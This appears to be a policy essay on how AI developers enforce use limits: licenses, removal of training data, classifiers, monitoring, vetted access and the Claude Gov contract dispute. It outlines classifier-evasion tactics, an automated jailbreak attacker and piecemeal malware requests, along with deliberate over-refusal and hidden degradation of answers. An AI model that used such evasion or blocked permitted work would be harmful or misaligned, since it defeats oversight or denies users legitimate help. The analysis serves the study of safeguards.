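California has tried to combine the two approaches in its AI Transparency Act, which requires developers of certain generative AI systems to add a hidden marker to the content those systems produce, so that people can identify it later. A developer that licenses its system to another company must require that company, by contract, to keep the system capable of adding the marker.

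If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this capability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. In 2025 the state postponed the start of the act from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

Henderson and Lemley doubt this will achieve much with open-weight models, because they doubt the required license term is enforceable. But the statute itself imposes the duty to stop using the system after revocation, so the state should be able to enforce it even if the developer has no copyright and no valid contract claim.

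The 96 hours begin only when the developer discovers the change, and a licensee with its own copy can make the change in private. Some developers would need a different license before they could comply. BigScience's license, for instance, grants irrevocable permission.

Compliance with a mandatory term about the marker is still easier to check than compliance with one about surveillance or military use. An investigator with access to the modified system can generate an image and check it for the marker. To show that someone used a model for surveillance, the investigator would need to know what the output was for.

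### Leaving hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers of open-weight models can also build protection into the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove refusal training, but a developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning a dangerous skill, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with its Kimi models in 2026.

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom license. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, published by *Data Points*, likens the license to Llama's. Companies that earn more than $20 million a year from selling access to models must negotiate a separate agreement, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". These terms protect Moonshot's revenue but do nothing to prevent hacking. TechInformed reports that government evaluators found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (code that takes advantage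 of a software flaw) or carry out offensive cyber operations.

For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practiced on, but kept the general coding training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot did this in October, before it released the weights, because it could not recall them afterward.

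Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts to its model's hacking skills by comparing the released model with a similar version trained without them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
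| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so the general improvement between the two models far outweighed the effect of the cuts. Exploiting a flaw probably depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. An attacker could also use another model, such as DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7 percent of the tasks by Moonshot's count.

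Even so, unlike a license, the reduction affects everyone who downloads the model, including people who got it from an unofficial site and never saw Moonshot's terms.

Cutting training data hurts defenders as well as attackers. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations find flaws in their own software, and a model worse at exploiting flaws may be less useful for that work. A license can allow a company to test its own systems and forbid it to attack anyone else's, but a gap in the training data limits both uses.

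Removing military material from Llama's training data would probably not have prevented ChatBIT, because its developers supplied the military dialogue themselves.

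## Commercial AI services that combine terms, safeguards and vetted access

Moonshot cut Kimi's hacking skills before release because it would have no control over the weights afterward. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can leave such skills in and limit who can use them.

### One request, from refusal to suspension

A user might ask Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released to the general public in November 2026, to write code that breaks into a hospital's network. Anthropic's usage policy forbids this, but technical safeguards are the first obstacles. Fable may refuse, because Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers also check the request, and the answer as the model produces it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send requests flagged by the cybersecurity classifiers to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less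 capable model, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The user then gets weaker help or a second refusal.

A user who keeps trying leaves a record, because Anthropic by default keeps Fable's prompts and answers for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It looks for patterns in them afterward. Someone who has made the same request in twenty different ways is easier to spot this way than from any one prompt. Anthropic can then review the account and suspend it.

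The contract matters mostly at this later stage. A business customer's prompts may contain trade secrets or patients' records, and a developer that stored and read them without permission could break a confidentiality promise or a privacy law. The customer gives that permission by accepting the terms of service. The terms also give the developer the right to suspend a paying customer, which might otherwise be a breach of contract.

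That right can be broad. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals access to riskier capabilities, but the company may withdraw that access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic therefore interprets the limit first, and a customer who disagrees has to dispute that interpretation without access. By contrast, the standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires the supplier to keep performing during a dispute.

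Anthropic has also explained why it doesn't rely on the contract alone to enforce some restrictions. The *System Card* for its earlier model Fable 5 noted that using Claude to develop competing models already violated the terms of service. Anthropic still added safeguards that made the model less helpful to people building advanced language models. According to Fortune (2026), it argued that enforcing the rule this way "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

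The safeguards would have affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, and Anthropic at first planned to hide them from users. It later apologized and made them visible. Unlike a contract, which users can read before accepting and dispute afterward, a hidden safeguard can weaken users' answers without their knowing there is anything to dispute.

### What the classifiers stop, and at what cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed measurements of a hosted safeguard. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested four versions of the company's classifiers on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples it generates from a written set of rules, the "constitution" in their name.

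The older version used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer on its own. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made little sense without the prompt. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to evade but used 50% more compute.

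To reduce computation, the system runs a light check before a heavier one. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, a specially trained copy of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores.

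Anthropic paid people to try to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a flaw as serious if a single method of attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the older version | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
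|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paid attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find, and no method that worked on all eight questions. They found two, five and one serious flaws in the three newer versions, too few to show which version is the most robust. Experts outside the paid program found methods that worked on every question against the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort, so the paid attackers' results may understate what a well-equipped group can do.

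Getting past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When the researchers applied two methods of disguise to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one method and to 32.3 percent with the other.

When the researchers ran the final version in the background on real traffic in December 2025, it would have refused one request in 2,000. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of wrong refusals is lower. The first such classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an additional 0.38 percent of conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. If the older version in the 2026 tests added about as much, the final one adds less than 1 percent.

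Classifiers can handle weapons requests more easily than cybersecurity requests. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but security professionals routinely look for flaws in software and test whether an attacker could exploit them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The company calls this extra blocking a safety margin.

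Anthropic expected the margin to frustrate some users. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that less than 5 percent of sessions triggered a safeguard on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on mistaken ones. A session can contain many requests, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the one in 2,000 for the weapons classifiers.

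Fable 5 was hard to misuse for hacking. SC Media reports that the model's safeguards blocked every offensive task when testers did not try to evade them. Anthropic then used an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded in 5.4 percent of attempts, compared with 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not seen the attacker succeed on more realistic ones.

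Anthropic has since narrowed the margin in some places. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions. With the next version, Fable 5.1, programmers could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that second reduction came from forbidding less, because Anthropic began to let Fable users search for software flaws, though not write exploits for them.

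### The June 2026 shutdown

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. The controls barred foreign nationals from accessing the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

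Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic said the danger had been small because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

The episode shows how much control a developer keeps over a hosted model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its users within a day or so and repaired a safeguard within three weeks. Meta could have done neither with the copy of Llama behind ChatBIT. But a developer can enforce a rule about who may use a model only as precisely as it can identify its users. Anthropic could have added a nationality clause to its terms that afternoon, but it could not have told which users were breaking it.

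### Influence campaigns that OpenAI found and banned

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, but the Russian operators used virtual private networks to hide their location. They ran a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, through an invented person named Mia Clark. They wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The center recruited local staff who apparently believed they were doing ordinary research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Those employees, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what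 the center published.

The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but they mostly used it to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Refusing the report requests because of their form would have been hard to justify, since millions of people ask for help with progress reports. However, the contents of these requests gave OpenAI a description of the campaign in the operators' own words.

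By then much of the material was in circulation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian group had invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. Huo Jingnan's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (NPR, 2026) reports that the operators claimed news outlets had picked up false stories and a member of the European Parliament had responded. OpenAI looked into the claims and found that stories planted in established outlets seemed to have reached more people than posts from fake social media accounts. It rated the Russian campaign Category 5, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted.

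Closing the accounts did not withdraw any of those articles. OpenAI passed information about both groups to the authorities. A contract claim could hardly have improved on that, since OpenAI had little prospect of collecting damages from people who had hidden their names and location.

Some banned users also return. In October 2024 OpenAI described "Stop News", a Russian campaign apparently run by a marketing company. A year later it was again banning accounts linked to the campaign. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the group had also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. Suspension therefore makes a persistent group's work slower and harder but does not necessarily stop it.

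### Harm that no single request reveals

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers cannot solve misuse by training better refusals, because whether an answer is harmful often depends on facts unavailable to the model. The harm in a phishing email, for example, comes from the website it links to, which the model has no access to. They compare trying to build a model nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer nobody can misuse. They conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email providers' filters.

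The argument applies strongly to influence campaigns and surveillance, where the individual tasks are writing, translating, sorting and summarizing. It applies less to weapons recipes, which are dangerous whoever asks for them and which the classifiers handle best.

Exchange classifiers supply a little of the missing context by reading the answer with its prompt, and monitoring an account over time supplies more. The person linked to Chinese law enforcement whom ChatGPT refused to help with a smear campaign had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI inferred from those status reports that the campaign was part of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government.

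Monitoring can also catch people who split a task into smaller requests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking users who asked ChatGPT for malware and, when it refused, asked for the code one piece at a time. The sequence of requests was suspicious even though each piece could have belonged to a legitimate program.

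In these cases, though, the users revealed their intent, either by describing their work or by first asking for something forbidden. A careful fraudster would pose as a marketer from the start, and his account would look like a marketer's. He could also spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models, so that no developer saw the whole sequence. He would add the malicious link outside the service, once the email was written. Account monitoring therefore answers Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only for harm that leaves traces in the account.

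A developer can get another part of the context by finding out who the customer is before giving it access.

### One model with two levels of access

A request to break into a bank's network may come from a thief or a security firm the bank has hired. Anthropic's classifiers can't reliably distinguish the two, so since June 2026 the company has sold the same model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Claude Mythos has some of those safeguards relaxed and is available only to organizations and people Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current versions in November.

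Vetted access is a promising place to look for evidence on whether contracts can replace safeguards in commercial AI. One group of customers gets the same underlying model as others, but with fewer technical limits, in exchange for accepting other conditions.

The arrangement grew out of Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that the company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic substituted restricted access for the missing safeguards and gave the model to companies that could use it to repair important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organizations.

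About two months later, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that roughly 150 more organizations would join. The flaw count shows that the partners did useful defensive work, but it doesn't show whether anyone at a partner organization also used the model for something forbidden. The partners had good reason to fix their own products and much to lose from a scandal, so even a perfect record would reveal little about how a customer that wanted the forbidden use would behave.

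Some contract terms proved too strict for the program's purpose. The agreements included confidentiality protections, which partners had sought because they feared that attackers would target them. In May, Anthropic loosened these so that partners could share their findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed the usual responsible disclosure rules (The Star, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026). A contract with a few dozen known partners is quicker to revise than the licenses on JSHint and BLOOM.

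### What approved customers have to accept

Anthropic reorganized access for security work in October 2026 into three tiers. They cover Mythos and recent versions of the Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, confirming and repairing flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids |
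| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Default limit on users | None | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organizations provide their registration details. A company that wants its own staff to run break-in tests must also show that it has a real security program, for example with a recent certificate, and that the testers are skilled. Applicants attest to their own security controls, such as background checks and strong login protection. Anthropic can easily check some of this evidence in a public registry, but it has to take the applicant's word for much of the rest.

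The usage policy still applies in full, and every tier forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. In-house teams with Red Team Access must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. In this case, a promise does replace a safeguard. Fable 5.1's classifiers redirected requests for exploits, but an approved tester can have one written on the understanding that the system's owner has agreed. Anthropic may be unable to see that agreement when the request arrives.

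Other terms limit how customers can extend access to others. Approval covers work on the customer's own systems, and a security firm needs separate permission to serve clients. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only the finished work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's clients prompt the model themselves. It can remove a firm that serves clients without approval.

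Technical controls support several of these promises. Customers never hold the weights, so they can pass on only access, which Anthropic limits with short-lived login credentials. If an organization with one of the higher tiers exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose their special access, without a lawsuit or a human decision, until it is back within the limit.

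Anthropic also offers some customers the results of Mythos's work without open access to the model. Its Claude Security product scans a company's code and suggests repairs. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, the product gives users the flaw or the patch but rejects requests to carry out an attack. Because this safeguard is built into the product, Anthropic needs to trust those users less.

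### Who keeps the logs

Monitoring is a condition of approved access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a default of 30 days of data retention for safety purposes, and people may review conversations that the automated systems flag. These records matter more when fewer classifiers restrict a tester, because they may be Anthropic's only chance to notice that the tester has gone beyond authorized work.

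Some customers are exempt, however. Banks and hospitals, for example, often don't want a supplier to keep their data, and certain organizations had already negotiated zero data retention. Those in the verification program may keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 for now. They have relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic has no stored conversations to examine. Anthropic therefore relies more on vetting and the contract for these customers than anywhere else in its commercial service, though the model still runs on servers the customer doesn't control and some refusals and classifiers remain.

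Anthropic treats the exemption as temporary. It is introducing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on conversations kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer does any human review. More than 100 customers helped design the system.

This should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch them too. It is less reassuring if the customer's management has decided to break the terms, because the customer would then be reviewing alerts about its own violations. Much depends on what the automated system reports to Anthropic and whether it can cut off access without the customer's help. The Navy was likewise responsible for tracking its own use of Bitmanagement's program, and the tracking failed without the company's knowledge.

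### Vetting at OpenAI, and who gets turned away

OpenAI announced a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, on April 14, about a week after Glasswing began (AppSec Santa, 2026). The same newsletter lists an April 30 TechCrunch report that OpenAI had restricted access to its Cyber model after criticizing Anthropic for limiting Mythos. Google is a Glasswing partner, and in June it was working with Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

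If several leading developers screen customers for access to the same capabilities, a customer that one of them rejects has fewer alternatives. The screening doesn't limit access to open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people can download without vetting.

Anthropic may reject applicants for reasons other than doubts about their identity. In October 2026, it wrote that it considers the legal environment an organization works in and the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over access. It takes "a more cautious approach" to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the capabilities on or put them to another use. Government teams that test their own systems can still apply. But for the customers most likely to want a model for surveillance, Anthropic's commercial program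 relies more on its freedom to refuse access than on their promises.

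## Claude on classified networks under a restriction Anthropic could not monitor

Starting in March 2025, the Department of War used Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic built for national security work, under a policy that allowed many military uses but banned two. Anthropic could not monitor the department's networks, so the arrangement tests a use restriction that had very little technical backing.

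Outsiders know about this arrangement mainly because of a lawsuit. In early 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from certain procurements on security grounds, and Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic in August, but the government won a parallel case in the D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in September.

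Lin based her account of the technology largely on sworn statements by Anthropic employees. The company had a reason to stress how little control it had, because the department had accused it of being able to sabotage the model. But the department was in a good position to contradict those statements if they were wrong, and it offered no evidence against them.

### From Anthropic to the department

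Claude Gov reached the department through other companies' platforms. The blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) names Palantir, a data-analysis company, as one of them. In this arrangement, the platform company is the prime contractor, which contracts directly with the government, and Anthropic is its supplier. Anthropic also won its own two-year agreement with the department in July 2025.

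| Link | What it supplied | Use restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to the prime contractor | The Claude Gov model | The contractor agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, with an addendum for government work |
| Prime contractor to the department | A platform that included Claude | The department used Claude subject to that policy |
| Anthropic to the department, from July 2025 | Help in adopting AI across the department, for up to $200 million | The contract contained both bans, according to thezvi |

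The length of the contracting chain affects who could enforce the policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, referred to the limits as terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". If the department had broken a term that appeared only in that contract, Anthropic would probably have needed the contractor to bring a claim, and the contractor would have been reluctant to sue such an important customer.

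Assuming the direct agreement contained the bans, it put Anthropic in a stronger position, because Anthropic could take a dispute over them directly to the contracting officer.

### What the policy allowed

The policy for the department's work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations (attacks on an opponent's computers). In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also mentioned operational planning and simulation among the work Claude supported.

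The department remained barred throughout from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which thezvi describes as using autonomous weapons with no human in the chain of decisions leading to an attack.

The surveillance ban could be hard to apply because the policy allowed much of the same work against foreign targets. An analyst who searches intercepted messages for a foreign suspect's contacts will probably find some Americans among them. Someone has to decide how many Americans, and how much information about each, would turn the search into mass surveillance. As thezvi points out, American law has no standard definition of domestic mass surveillance. The department's own lawyers would normally have answered the question first, and Anthropic might never have learned that it had come up.

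### Three layers of protection

Lin found that only part of the protection on commercial Claude carried over to Claude Gov.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the department |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to follow human values and intentions | Also shapes the model, but makes it more willing to handle classified material |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
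| Usage policy | Anthropic can enforce it by suspending accounts | Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it |

Training was the only technical safeguard that could still change an answer. According to thezvi, Claude Gov could refuse requests and was not a "helpful only" model, one that tries to do whatever the user asks. But refusals were poorly suited to enforcing the surveillance ban, because legitimate intelligence work required Claude Gov to do the same kinds of tasks as banned surveillance.

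The monitor might have recorded signs of a forbidden program, but only the department or its contractor could have read them. Anthropic could not see the prompts either. After Anthropic delivered a finished model, the department and outside cloud companies tested it with prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic responded to their feedback but did not run or supervise the tests.

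Once the department put the model into use, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. The model did not change on its own. Instead of sending an update, as a software company would, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, which the department would test before deciding whether to use it. This was what Lin meant by "a purely contractual limit".

In March 2026, before Lin made these findings, thezvi wrote, based partly on private sources, that classifiers on Claude Gov could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis, and that Anthropic engineers who worked with the department could monitor queries. Lin's findings contradict most of this account. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the parallel case, also states that the company could not operate or access any classifiers on the deployed system.

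The brief accepts that Anthropic engineers with security clearances might work on a deployed model, but only if the department gave them access and supervised them. Such an engineer might notice a forbidden use, but secrecy rules could prevent the engineer from describing a classified program to the managers at Anthropic who would have to decide how to respond.

### The question about the Venezuela raid

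Anthropic therefore depended on other people to tell it about a breach. A contractor might report one, or an official might leak it to a journalist. The department's feedback might also contain a clue, such as a complaint that Claude was bad at linking Americans' travel records to their phone numbers. Without a report or a clue, Anthropic could only ask the department whether it was following the restriction.

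An Anthropic executive did ask about one operation, apparently the January 2026 raid in Venezuela in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, though Lin's order does not name it. Michael said in a declaration to the court that, in a comment to a company that supplied the department with operational software, the executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude. Lin noted that the record does not show why the executive made the comment. The executive may have doubted that Claude could do the work reliably or had a legal or moral concern.

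The department took the comment as a challenge. In the memorandum that justified the supply-chain-risk designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use "clearly permitted" by their own terms during active military operations. He thought this worsened the company's "hostile posture". Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that operation, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it.

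Both sides agreed that the policy allowed the use, so the episode is not evidence of a breach. But it suggests that a supplier could suffer for asking about compliance. When Anthropic hosts a model, it can examine an account's activity without accusing anyone. Here, a single comment to a contractor became one of the government's reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. A supplier that expects this reaction will probably ask fewer questions, making it even less likely to discover a real breach.

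The department may have had reasonable concerns too. Questions about a secret operation can spread information about it, and an officer who expects a supplier to object afterward may hesitate to rely on its product. A contract could address both by giving the supplier the right to put questions to a named official with the necessary clearance. Lin's order mentions no such right.

### Exceptions by telephone

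A month before the raid, Anthropic and the department had discussed how exceptions to the bans might work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. This was his basis for writing that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

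Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role and says it proposed contract language disclaiming any veto over operations. Amodei wrote in March that the two bans concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. Michael described calls that Lin treated as an offer to relax the policy, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

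Michael and Lin could both be describing the same offer accurately. A customer who can request exceptions to a ban has more freedom than one under an absolute ban. But an officer who needs an answer during an attack may see little difference between requesting an exception and requesting approval.

In either case, the call would have had only legal effect. Anthropic could not turn Claude Gov off, so the model would have worked the same way whether or not anyone called. Anthropic would have learned something from the calls about how the department wanted to use Claude, but only when the department itself thought a use was forbidden. If the department's lawyers decided that a program was not mass surveillance, nobody would have had a reason to call.

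### Refusals at the CDC

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had the opposite problem in 2025. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Lin's order does not describe the requests, but an agency that studies dangerous diseases may need to ask questions that someone planning a biological attack would also ask.

Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to let the CDC use the model for its work, and later told the department that the problem was "almost resolved". Lin found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. Government lawyers still cited the incident as one reason the department had lost trust in the company.

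A contractual limit would not have interrupted the CDC's work, because it leaves the decision to people who know why a request was made. Anthropic had a similar reason to make Claude Gov more willing to work with classified documents, which commercial Claude may refuse to handle.

On the other hand, the CDC's problem was easy to discover because its staff could see the refusals and had reason to complain. If an official had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, they would have received a useful answer and had no reason to tell Anthropic.

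### What the contract achieved

No breach of either ban is on record. Anthropic says the department accepted the restrictions for more than a year, and during that time it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei told the department he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. Anthropic also says in its brief that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has never said he intends to use Claude for either banned purpose.

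This is weak evidence that the department complied, because the public record would probably look much the same if the department had secretly broken a ban. Amodei could not see the prompts, so he could know only what others told him. The department compiled the official record to justify its action against Anthropic, and had no reason to include evidence of its own violations. It did audit Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but Lin's order describes no similar check on how the department used Claude.

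Even if the department complied fully, the contract may not have been the reason. To show that it made a difference, someone would need to identify a program the department wanted and could lawfully run but gave up because of the policy. Neither Lin's order nor Anthropic's brief identifies one.

The department's later effort to remove the bans is some evidence that they mattered. If officials had felt free to ignore the policy, they would have had less reason to spend months negotiating over it. But they may have objected on principle to a supplier setting limits, whether or not those limits affected any current program. thezvi summed up the department's attitude as "no one tells us what to do". Officials may also have been thinking of future uses, since the dispute began when the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform.

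### Lawyers and compliance staff

The best argument for the contract is that Anthropic did not need to see the prompts if someone at the department could see them and took the policy seriously. A large government department has lawyers who review new programs, contract managers, and compliance staff. Many of them have the clearances and background knowledge that Anthropic lacked. They can also object before a program begins, which a court hearing a breach claim cannot do.

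A contract may be especially useful to these lawyers when a program is legal. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, explains that intelligence agencies can lawfully analyze commercial databases of information about Americans. A lawyer uneasy about such a program may have no statute to cite against it. If the contract bans mass surveillance, the lawyer can at least tell a superior that the program would breach it. Carson was discussing a later contract between the department and OpenAI, but his explanation applies here too. He thinks intelligence work ultimately depends on trusting people to act in good faith, and that history has usually, though not always, justified that trust.

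But good faith does not guarantee competent monitoring. The government failed to police its own use in the Bitmanagement and 4DD cases, where it only had to count copies or processor cores. To enforce a surveillance ban, staff would have to review what analysts asked Claude to do and why.

Analysts could also break the ban by accident. During the negotiations, Anthropic warned the department that using Claude for domestic surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A lawyer might approve a narrow search and never learn that Claude had gathered far more. Someone would have to examine the results to catch this, but in a secret program very few people may be allowed to see them.

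When a contract term is unclear, the department's lawyers can be expected to favor a reading that lets the department proceed, because it is their client. If senior officials have already decided to run a program, they may overrule a lawyer who objects, and secrecy rules would make it hard for that lawyer to tell Anthropic.

Anthropic could not switch off the model the department already had, but it had some leverage outside the courts because it could refuse to supply the next one. That leverage was greater while the department had few alternatives. Anthropic's complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most advanced) on the department's classified systems. OpenAI and xAI had also signed contracts for classified work by early March 2026, though thezvi reported that their models were not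 yet ready.

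## The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's restrictions and the two court rulings

In fall 2025, the Department of War and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its use restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

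### The ultimatum and the designations

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth, the defense secretary, made this demand a general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic now needed an exception to that policy. Even so, Amodei and Michael, the department's negotiator, kept trading drafts by email until early March.

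Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on an Anthropic executive's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense.

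These threats were hard to reconcile, because a company can't easily be both a danger to the department's systems and essential to them. But either one would have stopped the bans from restricting the department. Forcing Anthropic to remove the limits would probably have been harder if they had been in the model itself, because its engineers would have had to train a new model, while lawyers can strike a contract clause in minutes.

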